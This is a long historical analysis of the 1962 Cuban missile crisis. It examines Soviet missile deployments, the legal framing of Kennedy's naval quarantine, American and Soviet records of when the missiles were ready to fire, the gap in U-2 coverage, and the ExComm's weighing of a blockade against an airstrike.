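# The naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 as a graduated response under a closing deadline

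## What happened in October 1962, and what do the terms mean?

The Cuban missile crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the autumn of 1962 over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, a communist-ruled island about 90 miles from Florida. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, had secretly shipped the missiles there. An American spy plane photographed them on 14 October, while Soviet crews were still building the launch sites. President John F. Kennedy responded on 22 October with a limited naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and kept an airstrike in reserve. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. The American ships stayed in place until 20 November, when Kennedy announced in *The President's News Conference* (1962) that Khrushchev had also promised to withdraw Il-28 bombers.

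### What the Soviet Union was sending

On 24 May 1962, the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, and the chief of the general staff, Matvei Zakharov, sent Khrushchev a plan to deploy Soviet forces to Cuba. Their *Memorandum from Malinovsky and Zakharov on deployment of Soviet Forces to Cuba* (1962) proposed sending 40 missile launchers, 60 missiles and 60 warheads, within a force of about 44,000 troops. Much of the force was meant to defend the island, including antiaircraft missiles, 40 MiG-21 fighters, missile boats and four motorised rifle regiments with tanks. The plan also included short-range nuclear weapons, which Washington did not know about. Malinovsky and Zakharov estimated that the move would require 70 to 80 ships. Khrushchev and the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, concluded their secret agreement in July, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Cuban Missile Crisis,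 October 1962*.

The plan included two types of long-range missile: the R-12 (NATO's SS-4), a medium-range ballistic missile (MRBM) with 24 launchers, and the R-14 (SS-5), an intermediate-range ballistic missile (IRBM) with 16. The *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* of 19 October, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, gives American analysts' estimates of their ranges as 1,020 nautical miles for the R-12 and 2,200 for the R-14. The analysts judged that a mixed force could strike almost every target in the United States. Even the R-12 could reach Washington, New Orleans and Dallas. Crews could fire it from field launchers with mobile equipment, whereas the R-14 needed fixed sites and months of construction.

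*Report of Major-General Igor Demyanovich Statsenko, Commander of the 51st Missile Division* (Statsenko, 1962) dates the first delivery of R-12s to 9 September, when the motor ship *Omsk* brought six missiles into the port of Casilda. The Moscow Times' *Russian Defense Ministry Releases Cuban Missile Crisis Records* (2017) gives the same date. By 22 October Statsenko had 42 R-12s on the island, six of them for training, along with 36 warheads and 7,956 people. The regiments with the R-14s never arrived, and some of the ships carrying his men and equipment turned back when Kennedy announced the quarantine. A naval cordon could therefore keep out the longer-range R-14s, but it could do nothing directly about the 36 live R-12s already ashore.

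### Why Khrushchev sent them

Historians now give most weight to two Soviet motives for placing missiles in Cuba, defending the island and changing the nuclear balance. Officials in Washington at the time also gave serious weight to a third, Berlin.

The argument that the Soviet deployment was meant to defend Cuba starts from earlier American actions against Castro. In April 1961 a force of Cuban exiles organised by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs and failed. Kennedy's administration then began Operation Mongoose, a covert programme to get rid of Castro, and American forces in the Caribbean practised removing a fictional dictator called Ortsac, Castro spelled backwards. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, finds that Khrushchev was more convinced than his own intelligence analysts that an invasion was coming. In a top secret order of 8 September, the Soviet commanders Malinovsky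 and Zakharov (1962), in *Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces*, described the deployment as joint defence of the Soviet Union and Cuba. The order is decent evidence because it was not written for propaganda, but an order to a field commander is unlikely to record everything Khrushchev hoped to gain.

The United States had a large nuclear advantage. Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, estimates that it could have attacked the Soviet Union with about 3,500 nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had about 42 intercontinental missiles and 160 long-range bombers that could reach the United States. Forty launchers in Cuba would have nearly doubled the number of Soviet land-based missile launchers within range of American cities. But George, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, cites a later estimate that the missiles added only about 50 per cent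 to the destructive power Moscow could deliver on American targets, and did not give it a good first-strike capability.

The United States had its own missiles close to Soviet territory. Morgan counts 30 Jupiters in Italy and 15 in Turkey, and treats the Turkish ones as more an insult to Khrushchev than a military problem. They became part of the settlement that ended the crisis.

The Berlin explanation is that Khrushchev meant the missiles as leverage for when he reopened the question of West Berlin, which American, British and French troops held deep inside East Germany and which he wanted them to leave. He had hinted that he would do so after the American congressional elections in November, and George reports that Kennedy and his advisers took this explanation seriously. Khrushchev never raised Berlin during the crisis, however, and Morgan says the theory has almost disappeared because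 nobody has made a persuasive case for it. It still matters for understanding Kennedy, because he had to act on what he believed at the time.

Morgan ranks the strategic balance and the defence of Cuba above Khrushchev's need for a success and his resentment of the Jupiters, and thinks no motive was strong enough on its own. The two leading motives are hard to separate, because a missile that could hit Washington both narrowed the nuclear gap and made an invasion of Cuba more dangerous. But defending Cuba does not easily explain the R-14s, which could reach Los Angeles. It is not obvious why that added threat would deter an invasion if the threat to Washington and Dallas would not.

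### The September warnings

Kennedy publicly warned against offensive missiles in Cuba before anyone in Washington had proof of them. American intelligence had tracked Soviet arms shipments to the island through the summer, and Republicans, notably Senator Kenneth Keating, accused the administration of timidity. On 4 September, in *Statement on Cuba*, Kennedy (1962) confirmed that Soviet antiaircraft missiles had arrived but said there was no evidence of offensive ground-to-ground missiles. "Were it to be otherwise," he added, "the gravest issues would arise."

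On 13 September Kennedy went further. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1962) said that if Cuba became an offensive base "of significant capacity for the Soviet Union", the United States would do "whatever must be done to protect its own security". A reporter asked when a defensive build-up would become offensive, and whether it would take an overt act. Kennedy replied that the presence of offensive missiles would itself change the nature of the threat, so the test was the kind of weapon, regardless of what Khrushchev meant to do with it.

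George argues that Kennedy gave the pledge largely, though not only, for domestic reasons, and that he thought it most unlikely the Soviets would put him to the test. But once the missiles were discovered, breaking the pledge would have been very damaging, because his officials had spent weeks telling voters that Keating was wrong, and a retreat would have led Khrushchev and America's allies to doubt other American commitments.

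Some critics conclude that Kennedy created a dangerous crisis to protect his own political position. They can point to his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, who at first argued that "a missile is a missile" and that the ones in Cuba changed little. George answers that McNamara underestimated the military effect, ignored the diplomatic one and soon changed his mind. The critics have a stronger case about how the pledge came about than about what Kennedy could do with it by October, when he could no longer withdraw it without consequences.

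The warnings also came late. Soviet planning had begun in May, and the first missiles reached Cuba between Kennedy's two statements. By then a warning could only have persuaded Khrushchev to halt an operation already under way. On 8 September, four days after the first statement, the Soviet General Staff told Statsenko's division to get ready for combat as quickly as possible. Three days later the Soviet government publicly declared that its arms for Cuba were "designed exclusively for defensive purposes". Kennedy (1962) quoted this assurance in his *Address on the Buildup of Arms in Cuba* on 22 October and called it false.

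### The photographs and the ExComm

A U-2, an American reconnaissance plane that flew at about 21 kilometres, far above ordinary air traffic, found the missiles. On 14 October it took 928 photographs in a six-minute pass over Cuba, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Handling of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Analysts identified medium-range missiles in the photographs the next day. In a memorandum of 16 October, reproduced in Alpha History's *Probable Soviet MRBM sites in Cuba* (1962), the CIA placed two apparent deployment areas in the mountains about 50 nautical miles west-southwest of Havana.

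Kennedy heard the news that morning from McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, and called together the group that became known as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. Its members included McNamara, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother. They kept the discovery secret for six days while they argued, mainly over whether to bomb the sites or blockade the island.

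### Blockade and quarantine

In the traditional law of the sea, a blockade cuts off an enemy's ports or coast from trade with other countries. Colman (2019) explains in *Towards 'world support' and 'the ultimate judgment of history'* that lawyers regarded it as an act of war. That was awkward for Washington, which was not at war with Cuba, and more awkward because Vice President Lyndon Johnson and others had rejected calls for a blockade in late summer because it would be an act of war.

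American officials therefore chose the word "quarantine". In the State Department's account, a blockade was a wartime operation to crush a country's economy, while the quarantine was a selective effort to keep out offensive weapons. Kennedy (1962), in *Interdiction of the Delivery of Offensive Weapons to Cuba*, listed the items the Navy was to stop, which were bombers and their bombs, missiles and rockets for hitting surface targets from the ground or from aircraft, warheads for all of these, and supporting equipment. Food and fuel were not on the list, though the secretary of defense could add to it.

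Selectivity does not really separate a quarantine from a blockade, however. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (1962) noted that a blockading state may bar every cargo or only certain ones. The procedure at sea was also much the same. The Arizona Daily Star's *U.S. Begins Blockade of Cuba; Grim Warning Issued To Russia* reports that State Department officials conceded to reporters that the quarantine had the essential elements of a blockade, namely inspection, visit and search. Planners themselves had called it a "limited sea blockade" until 22 October, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*.

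The quarantine differed from a blockade in its legal claim. The United States declared no war and rested its case on a vote of the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body of the Americas. Most American jurists who published a view in the next year or two accepted the argument, Colman finds, but some American officials doubted it at the time. The word "quarantine" also helped diplomatically because it did not recall the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948–49.

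### Deterring an act and undoing one

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to start something. The opponent can comply without appearing to give in, because a leader who holds back can always claim never to have intended the act. Persuading an opponent to undo something already done is usually harder, because the opponent has committed money and reputation to it and everyone can see the retreat. Kennedy's September warnings were attempts at deterrence. In October he needed Khrushchev to remove weapons that were already in Cuba, and George points out that any public demand for this was bound to put Khrushchev's prestige at stake.

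Coercive diplomacy is the use of threats and limited force, with or without concessions, to persuade an opponent to stop or undo an action. George contrasts it with the "quick, decisive" military strategy of an airstrike. Bombs would have destroyed the missiles they hit whether or not Khrushchev agreed. Coercive diplomacy works only if the opponent decides to give way, so the side using it must consider how the opponent can retreat as well as how hard to press.

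A graduated response is a sequence of measures that starts with limited pressure and holds stronger steps in reserve. The term describes the order of the steps, while "coercive diplomacy" describes their purpose. Kennedy's policy fit both terms, with the quarantine as the first step and an airstrike held in reserve. If he had gone on to bomb the missile sites, his response would still have been graduated, but the attempt to persuade Khrushchev would have failed.

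It was clear how the quarantine would stop further deliveries, but not how it would get the existing missiles out of Cuba. George calls this the critical gap in the ExComm's first week of planning, and the administration had not closed it when Kennedy went on television.

### Chronology, September to November 1962

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | The *Omsk* lands the first six R-12 missiles at Casilda | Statsenko |
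| 11 September | The Soviet government says its arms for Cuba are purely defensive | Kennedy |
| 13 September | Kennedy gives his second public warning | Kennedy |
| 3 October | A congressional resolution supports the use of arms, if necessary, against a threatening build-up in Cuba | Council on Foreign Relations |
| 4 October | The *Indigirka* reaches Mariel with nuclear warheads, unknown to Washington | Norris |
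| 14 October | A U-2 photographs missile sites in western Cuba | Norris |
| 16 October | Bundy tells Kennedy, and the ExComm meets for the first time | Council on Foreign Relations |
| 16 October | The *Omsk*, on its second voyage, delivers the last seven missiles to arrive | Statsenko |
| 20 October | Kennedy decides on a quarantine and orders plans for an airstrike | Council on Foreign Relations |
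| 22 October | Kennedy reveals the missiles and announces the quarantine on television | Council on Foreign Relations |
| 23 October | The OAS backs action, and Kennedy signs the proclamation | Kennedy |
| 24 October | The quarantine takes effect at 14:00 Greenwich time | Kennedy |
| 26 October | Khrushchev offers a settlement in return for a promise not to invade Cuba | Council on Foreign Relations |
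| 27 October | Khrushchev adds a demand that the Jupiters leave Turkey | Office of the Historian |
| 27 October | A Soviet missile brings down a U-2 over Cuba and kills its pilot, Rudolf Anderson | Council on Foreign Relations |
| 27 October | Kennedy offers a no-invasion pledge in writing and the removal of the Jupiters in private | Council on Foreign Relations |
| 28 October | Khrushchev announces that he will withdraw the missiles | Office of the Historian |
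| 5 November | The *Aleksandrovsk* leaves Cuba with the warheads for the R-12s and R-14s | Norris |
| 20 November | Khrushchev agrees to remove the Il-28 bombers, and Kennedy lifts the quarantine | Kennedy |

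## How much time was left when the missiles were found?

American analysts told Kennedy during the crisis that some of the missiles in Cuba were already operational, and the Soviet record broadly supports them, although people often say that he acted before any could fire. The analysts had made this judgment by 18 October, two days after Kennedy learned of the missiles. The first Soviet regiment reached full combat readiness on 20 October, the day he decided on the quarantine. All 24 launchers for the medium-range R-12 were ready on 27 October, the day before Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

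The ExComm began its work hoping to act before the missiles became operational. On 16 October, intelligence officers told Kennedy that it was hard to say whether any already were, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the record* (1962). Firing required stable, hard platforms, and the photographs did not show whether the sites had them. The same day, McNamara argued that any open military action had to come before the missiles became operational, according to a memorandum by Marshall Carter, the deputy director of the CIA. Within two days, the analysts had concluded that it was too late to act before that point.

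### Emergency and full operational capability

Two committees of missile and nuclear specialists and the centre that interpreted reconnaissance photographs wrote the Joint Evaluations. The first, dated 18 October and published by the Office of the Historian, reported eight launchers and 16 missiles at two sites in western Cuba. It said the missiles "must be considered operational now", even though crews were still improving the sites.

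Two days later, the analysts qualified this in the Office of the Historian's *Supplement 1 to Joint Evaluation* (1962). They noted that three launchers and five missiles at one site near San Cristóbal were still bunched together in a field. A crew that wanted to fire at the first opportunity would have moved the launchers close to their firing positions. The analysts inferred that Soviet commanders wanted to bring whole regiments up to standard quickly rather than ready each missile as it arrived.

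The Office of the Historian's *Supplement 2 to Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962) defined two levels of operational capability on 21 October. A site had an emergency operational capability if it could launch some missiles when ordered to. It had a full operational capability if it was in a steady state of readiness, could fire its whole first load within about 6 to 8 hours, and could fire again 4 to 6 hours later. Each site had four launchers, so the first load was four missiles.

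The difference between emergency and full capability mattered less to Kennedy than it would to a Soviet planner who wanted many missiles to arrive together. The analysts expected each R-12 to carry a warhead of 2 to 3 megatons, so a single missile fired from a half-finished site could destroy much of a city. An emergency capability was therefore enough to make an American attack on the sites dangerous.

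On a strict reading, the Soviet force never quite met the second definition. It had 36 live missiles for 24 launchers, so after a first salvo only half the launchers could have fired again.

### The American estimates and the Soviet record

On 20 October the American intelligence agencies issued SNIE 11-19-62, an agreed estimate of what would follow from various American actions. In the text published by the CIA, they judged that 16 R-12 launchers "must be considered operational now". That afternoon, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), briefers told Kennedy that 16 missiles were operational.

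The two figures of 16 probably refer to different things. The estimate covered 16 launchers in two regiments, one near San Cristóbal and the other near Sagua la Grande, east of Havana. The briefers were summarising the Joint Evaluation of 19 October, in which only the San Cristóbal regiment was operational, with 16 missiles but eight launchers. On the day Kennedy chose the quarantine, his analysts therefore had two counts of ready launchers, eight in the Joint Evaluation and 16 in the estimate.

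By 28 October, the Office of the Historian's *Supplement 8 to Joint Evaluation* (1962) had estimated, mainly from low-altitude photographs taken two days earlier, that all 24 launchers were fully operational. Supplement 9, published by the National Security Archive (2022), reached the same conclusion from the photographs of 27 October.

The best Soviet evidence is the report by Statsenko, who commanded three R-12 missile regiments. Sidorov's regiment was in central Cuba, in the area the Americans called Sagua la Grande, and Statsenko planned to have it ready on 20 October. Bandilovsky's and Solovyov's regiments were in the west, in the area the Americans called San Cristóbal, with planned dates of 25 October and 1 November. The first two regiments were ready on schedule, and Solovyov's was ready five days early, on 27 October.

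| | American estimate | Soviet record, from Statsenko |
|---|---|---|
| First R-12s operational | Already operational on 18 October, near San Cristóbal (Office of the Historian) | 20 October, near Sagua la Grande |
| Launchers ready on 20 October | 16 (CIA) | 8 |
| First two San Cristóbal sites fully ready | One by 20 October, the other by 25 October (Office of the Historian) | 25 October |
| Sagua la Grande sites fully ready | 1 November (Office of the Historian) | 20 October |
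| All 24 R-12 launchers ready | By 28 October (Office of the Historian) | 27 October |
| Time needed to launch, 20 October | About 18 hours (JFK Library) or 8 hours or less (CIA) | 24 hours for the one regiment fully ready |
| Time needed to launch, 27–28 October | 6 to 8 hours (Office of the Historian) | 10 hours at Sagua la Grande, 14 to 16 in the west |
| R-14 sites ready | 1 to 15 December (Office of the Historian) | Planned for 7 November to 1 January, but the missiles never arrived |

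The American analysts estimated the overall date of readiness well but misjudged the order in which the regiments would be ready. They thought the Sagua la Grande regiment was still arriving on 17 October, because 35 vehicles appeared there in the hour and three-quarters between two photographic passes. But its last ship had docked on 8 October, and it was the first regiment to be ready. A planner who used the American dates to decide which sites to bomb first would have left the most prepared regiment until last.

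They also credited the Soviets with twice as many ready launchers on 20 October as Statsenko did. They were making a cautious assumption for military planners, while Statsenko was certifying that regiments had met a standard, so the difference is less of an error than it looks. Statsenko writes that by the morning of 23 October, Bandilovsky's regiment and half of Solovyov's were also "in essence ready", although engineers had not finished their positions. That brought the total to 20 of the 24 launchers a day before the quarantine took effect.

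### How long would a launch have taken?

Kennedy's briefers told him on 20 October that the Soviets could fire about 18 hours after deciding to. The agencies' estimate of the same date gave eight hours or less, depending on the condition of the site. The 18-hour figure had appeared in the Joint Evaluation of 18 October, so the briefers may have been repeating an older number.

For that day the older number was closer. According to Statsenko, Sidorov's regiment needed 24 hours to fire, and the western regiments, once ready, needed 14 to 16. The delay was mainly because convoys had to bring the warheads from a central store, which was 480 kilometres from Sidorov's regiment, 150 from Bandilovsky's and 110 from Solovyov's. Statsenko also blames a shortage of fuelling resources. On the night of 26 October he had warheads driven to Sidorov's sites, which cut that regiment's time from 24 hours to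 10.

American analysts could not allow for these journeys because they did not know whether there were any warheads on the island. They told planners to assume that warheads would be available once the missiles were otherwise operational. This was a prudent assumption about whether the Soviets could fire, but it made the time needed to launch look shorter than it was.

Soviet missile units did not generally keep their missiles ready to fire at once. CIA's *Khrushchev's Miscalculated Risk* (1964), a study of the build-up, uses Soviet documents to describe four degrees of readiness. In the normal state, a unit needed 6 to 20 hours to launch. With the warheads fitted, the propellant trucks loaded and the crews in position, it needed about two and a half hours. Once the missiles were upright and aimed, it needed about an hour, and once they were fuelled, about half an hour. Most of Statsenko's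 force was therefore in roughly the normal state for a Soviet missile unit at home, and Sidorov's regiment would have been a little slower to launch until its warheads arrived.

### Were only six to eight missiles ready?

Norris, citing Statsenko, gives a much lower figure of six to eight operational missiles on 28 October, when the order to dismantle them arrived. If this is right, the threat was at most a third of what Washington believed, and Kennedy had more time than anyone in the ExComm thought.

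The attribution is doubtful. Norris cites two works by the historian Steven Zaloga, from 1990 and 2002, in his notes for the figure. He does not cite the report in which Statsenko states that on 27 October the division could "deliver a strike from all 24 launchers". Norris is also inconsistent about what he is counting, referring to missiles in his main text and launchers in an appendix.

Statsenko also had reason to exaggerate. He was writing for his superiors after a humiliating withdrawal, and he praises his men for getting ready ahead of schedule. But he also complains about late ships, missing equipment and the failure to plan for the rainy season, and he admits that his crews would have needed most of a day to fire. A commander inventing a success would probably have left some of that out. American analysts, who had never seen his report, also concluded from photographs that there were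 24 launchers.

Norris adds that on 22 October no missile had yet been fuelled, targeted or joined to its warhead. This may well be true, and it does not contradict Statsenko, because a regiment that still needs 14 or 24 hours to fire has not yet done those things. The low figure may come from a stricter test of readiness. Sidorov's regiment had eight launchers and is the only one whose warheads Statsenko says he had moved to its sites, so counting only launchers with warheads nearby could give about eight. But this is a guess, because Norris does not explain the number.

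The CIA's 1964 reassessment is a better reason for caution. Its analysts were almost certain that all six R-12 sites could have launched some missiles by 28 October if they had warheads, but they doubted that all six had reached the standard normal in the Soviet Union. Some sites had unfinished hardstands and gravel roads. On 27 October ten trailers for oxidiser, the nitric acid that the R-12 carried to burn its fuel, were still at the port of Punta Gerardo. If all ten belonged to one site, that site might not have had enough oxidiser for its first four missiles. No photograph showed a missile long enough to have its nose cone attached. The CIA concluded that the force was probably not ready to play its full part in a coordinated strike on the United States.

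I would therefore rely most on Statsenko's figure of 24 launchers, but I take "ready" to mean able to fire within a day. I'm much less sure that they could have fired together.

### Forty-eight days, of which 35 had gone

Statsenko counts 48 days from the first missile ship's arrival on 9 September to the readiness of all 24 launchers on 27 October. A U-2 photographed the missiles on 14 October, 35 days into that period. That left 6 days before the first regiment was ready and 13 before the whole R-12 force was.

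Washington could not use all of that time. Ray Cline, who ran analysis at the CIA, later told Kennedy that it took about 24 hours to return, process and scan the film, and Kennedy did not learn of the missiles until 16 October. By then, 4 days remained before the first regiment was ready and 11 before the last. The ExComm spent the first 4 days arguing about what to do. When the quarantine took effect on 24 October, 3 days remained before the last regiment was ready.

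There may have been no time left before the first missile could be fired. CIA analysts thought in 1964 that at least one site could almost certainly have launched a missile by 14 October if warheads were present. They could not confirm that warheads were there, but the warheads had arrived on 4 October. But Statsenko's technicians finished testing them only by 15 October, and no regiment had yet met his standard of readiness. A launch on the day of the U-2 flight would have been slow and improvised, and it might have failed.

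An earlier flight could have given Kennedy much more time. The CIA believed that a convoy carried at least eight missiles from the port of Mariel to the San Cristóbal area on the night of 17 September. A clear photograph of the area the next day might have shown the missiles 26 days before the U-2 did, and 39 days before the force was complete. Kennedy could then have considered a blockade while most of the missiles were still at sea, since Statsenko had received only 14 of his eventual 42.

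### The gap in U-2 coverage

When Kennedy asked on 20 October, Cline told him that no U-2 had flown a reconnaissance mission over Cuba between 29 August and 14 October. According to the JFK Library, the reasons given were partly bad weather and a wish to avoid activating the SA-2 antiaircraft missiles that the Soviets were hurriedly installing. The SA-2 was the only weapon in Cuba likely to reach a U-2 at its normal altitude.

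Cline's dates were not quite right. The CIA's 1964 study says that a reconnaissance mission on 5 September showed the Sagua la Grande sites still empty. But the gap in coverage was real over San Cristóbal. Photographs from 29 August showed nothing there that analysts could connect with the R-12s, even in hindsight, and the next photographs showed missiles. Statsenko claims that the Americans made 23 flights over Cuba in September and that the Cubans detected seven of them. If his total is correct, it must include other aircraft or other parts of the island.

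On 23 October Robert Kennedy asked the ExComm why the intelligence agencies had not reported the missiles earlier. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* records general agreement that the speed of construction explained the delay. That explanation was convenient but incomplete. Although the crews built quickly, work had probably begun at most R-12 sites by mid-September, a month before the U-2 flew over them. The Americans missed that month of construction because they took no photographs of the sites.

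The missile sites were not especially hard to see from the air. Statsenko describes elaborate secrecy, with missiles moving only between midnight and five in the morning, decoy convoys, staged road accidents, and Soviet soldiers in Cuban uniforms who were forbidden to speak Russian. These measures were meant to deceive people on the ground and did little to hide the sites from aerial cameras. Statsenko admits that the tents his men had to live in became one of the main signs of their location. The CIA found no serious attempt before the crisis to hide the missiles themselves from aircraft.

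Informants on the ground described evictions of farmers near San Cristóbal in late August and the night journey of the missile convoy in September. But the CIA found that agents and refugees were often unreliable. One informant described 20 missiles leaving a Havana dock on a day when the ship that could have brought them was probably not there. Analysts needed photographs to tell which reports were accurate.

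### The September estimate

On 19 September, ten days after the first R-12 missiles reached Cuba, the heads of the American intelligence agencies approved SNIE 85-3-62, *The Military Buildup in Cuba*. In it, analysts recognised that missiles on the island would be useful to the Soviet Union but judged that it was unlikely to send them, because doing so would break with Soviet practice and carry more risk than Khrushchev had accepted before.

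The analysts had considered the consequences of being wrong. In the cable that carried their conclusions, *Telegram 78480 from McCone* (1962), they predicted that if an offensive Soviet base appeared, most Latin American governments would expect the United States to eliminate it. But they misjudged how likely such a base was, and they had made a similar error in August. In their 1 August estimate, quoted in a declassified intelligence review hosted by The Black Vault, they thought it unlikely that the Soviet bloc would station combat units of any kind in Cuba.

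The CIA's director, John McCone, was an exception. Rusk reminded the meeting of 16 October that McCone had predicted something of this sort in mid-August. But when the agencies approved the September estimate, he was on his honeymoon in France, sending cables to headquarters (McAuliffe, 1992, *CIA Documents on the Cuban Missile Crisis 1962*).

The estimators had asked whether a cautious Soviet leader would do something so dangerous. Their reasoning was sensible if Khrushchev saw the risks as Washington did, but he apparently did not. In 1964 the CIA's analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to accept the missiles, or at least not to use force to remove them.

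The estimate can explain little of the gap in coverage, because the gap had opened about two weeks before the agencies approved the estimate. Cline also gave other reasons for the gap. At most, the belief that missiles were unlikely made it harder to argue for risking a pilot over the SA-2s in late September and early October.

### Which deadline?

The ExComm's members talked about running out of time, but they had several deadlines in mind, and these closed at different speeds.

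One deadline was the moment when the first missile could fire. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who favoured an airstrike, argued on 19 October that a blockade would not remove the missiles, so they would become operational "and we can never again act", as McCone (1962) recorded in *Handwritten notes of meeting made by McCone*. But the analysts had judged some of the missiles operational the day before, so by his reasoning it was already too late for the airstrike he wanted.

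The completion of the whole R-12 force was a separate deadline, and the crisis brought it forward. The ships that turned back after Kennedy's speech had been carrying some of the staff and fuelling equipment for Solovyov's regiment. On the night of 24 October, Statsenko filled the gaps with vehicles and crews from his other regiments. Solovyov's regiment, whose missiles were already ashore, was therefore ready on 27 October instead of 1 November.

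The R-14s gave Kennedy much longer. On 19 October the analysts expected one of the two sites at Guanajay, near Havana, to be operational within six weeks and the other in the second half of December. The next day they changed the estimate for both to between 1 and 15 December, because construction was going faster than at similar sites in the Soviet Union. Kennedy concluded from these estimates that about 50 strategic missiles could be operational by mid-December if he did nothing about the sites.

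In 1964 the CIA thought that the first Guanajay site could have had an emergency capability by 12 November if its missiles had arrived. Statsenko, the Soviet missile commander, had planned for 7 November, but his installation crews had spent a month without equipment and were behind. The site's R-14 missiles were still at sea, so this was the only military deadline that a quarantine could postpone indefinitely.

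Time to keep the discovery secret was running out faster. On 20 October Bundy warned that press pressure was becoming intense, and suggested announcing that the United States had photographs of the missiles to hold reporters off until Kennedy spoke. A leak would have let Khrushchev speak first and ended the ExComm's chance to choose a response in private, though it would not have made any missile ready sooner. Kennedy went on television on 22 October.

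His speech in turn brought another deadline closer, the point at which American pilots could no longer find or safely reach the missiles. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had warned on 20 October that this was the last chance to destroy them before Soviet crews hid them. He was partly right, as the crews worked only at night after the speech. By 28 October American analysts saw that camouflage was becoming more widespread and effective and that equipment was dispersing.

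Air defences were improving too. On 18 October analysts believed that nine of the 22 known SA-2 sites were operational, and two days later their estimate was 20 of 24. On 24 October the Cubans began moving antiaircraft guns from Havana to protect the missile regiments. The Soviets had linked their air defences into a single system by 27 October, the day they shot down Anderson's U-2. The CIA believes this was earlier than they had planned.

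Low-level American flights had also convinced Statsenko that the Americans knew where his missiles were. On 24 October he decided to find new positions for them, and the next day his engineers worked out a substitute for a piece of equipment they lacked for the move. He had reported the plan to his superiors and was still preparing the move when Moscow ordered the division home.

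## Why did Kennedy choose a blockade over an airstrike?

Kennedy chose a blockade because his commanders could not promise that an airstrike would destroy all the missiles, and because he could still bomb the sites later if the blockade failed. Initially, on the morning of 17 October, he seemed "inclined to act promptly if at all, without warning", according to a memorandum by McCone in the CIA's *Crisis, October 16-28, 1962*. By the afternoon of 20 October he was ready to go ahead with a blockade, but he also wanted to be able to bomb the sites two or three days later.

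The records of Kennedy's deliberations from 16 to 20 October are uneven. He taped the meetings of 16 October and the main meeting of 18 October, so most of what his advisers said in them survives. Late on 18 October the group met in his private quarters, where he had no recorder, and he dictated a summary afterwards. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) prints this summary with the transcripts. Historians have minutes of the meeting on 20 October, when he made his decision. These give the conclusions but probably omit some of the hesitation.

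### Accepting the missiles, or asking for their removal

Kennedy could have done nothing, and McNamara made the best argument for this on the evening of 16 October. In the transcript published by Naftali and Zelikow in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, he said the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had told him that the missiles changed the strategic balance "substantially", but his own view was "not at all". At a meeting the next day, advisers pointed out that Western Europe, Greece and Turkey had lived within range of Soviet missiles for years.

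Late on 18 October, Bundy argued that any American action would bring a Soviet reprisal against Berlin, and that the allies would blame Washington for it. He preferred to take note of the missiles and wait. According to Kennedy's dictated summary, the others replied that they expected a confrontation over Berlin within two or three months anyway, and that by then Khrushchev would have a large missile force in Cuba and a reason to doubt that the United States would fight.

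Kennedy also felt bound by his September warnings, though he agreed that the Soviet Union could already destroy American cities without missiles in Cuba. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he remarked on 16 October.

Another way to avoid force was to send Castro a private message. On 16 October Edwin Martin, the State Department's head of Latin American affairs, outlined how this might work. A go-between would tell Castro that the Soviets had exposed him to an American attack and might give him up in exchange for concessions in Berlin, and give him 24 hours to respond. Rusk put the chance that Castro would break with Moscow at perhaps one in a hundred, and Kennedy saw little value in the idea.

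A message to Khrushchev had better advocates. Charles Bohlen, a Soviet specialist who was about to leave for Paris, wrote that Kennedy should try diplomacy before using force. He saw no danger in a private letter if the decision to remove the missiles was firm, and he thought Khrushchev's reply would be informative. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, added that Khrushchev would have to show the letter to his colleagues, who might restrain him.

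A letter alone put no pressure on Khrushchev to answer quickly. McCone expected him to offer negotiations that would keep Washington from acting while the missile crews went on working. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, asked what Khrushchev could say that would remove the danger, since he might promise to withdraw the missiles "sometime" and then do the opposite. McNamara thought a warning might give Khrushchev a way out, but feared that "once you start down that course he outmaneuvers you".

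### What could an airstrike destroy?

The planned airstrike kept growing. Planners measured it in sorties, or single flights by one aircraft. On 16 October McNamara thought 50 to 100 sorties was the fewest anyone would dare send against the missiles, though earlier in the same meeting he had said several hundred. Overnight the Joint Staff, which planned for the Chiefs, drew up five versions of an attack.

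| Plan | Targets | Sorties |
|---|---|---|
| I | Missile and nuclear storage sites | 52 |
| II | The same, plus Il-28 bombers and MiG-21 fighters | 104 |
| III | The same, plus other aircraft, antiaircraft and cruise missiles, and missile boats | 194 |
| IV | All military targets except tanks | 474 |
| V | All military targets, before an invasion | 2,002 |

By 20 October McNamara was describing a strike of 800 sorties. Naftali and Zelikow explain that the number rose first because analysts found new targets, and later because planners added escorts, attacks on air defences and flights to photograph the results. Taylor, exasperated, told the other Chiefs, "You are defeating yourselves with your own cleverness, gentlemen."

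Kennedy was at first attracted to a strike on the missiles alone. He thought it would be easier to defend politically than a general attack and less likely to start a wider war. Bundy agreed, since the United States would be attacking only the weapons it had warned about. On 18 October Kennedy compared it to the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian revolt in 1956, which had ended before anyone could respond. The Chiefs preferred no military action at all to such a limited strike, because it would leave Cuban and Soviet aircraft free to retaliate. Taylor warned that Florida had almost no defence against low-flying bombers.

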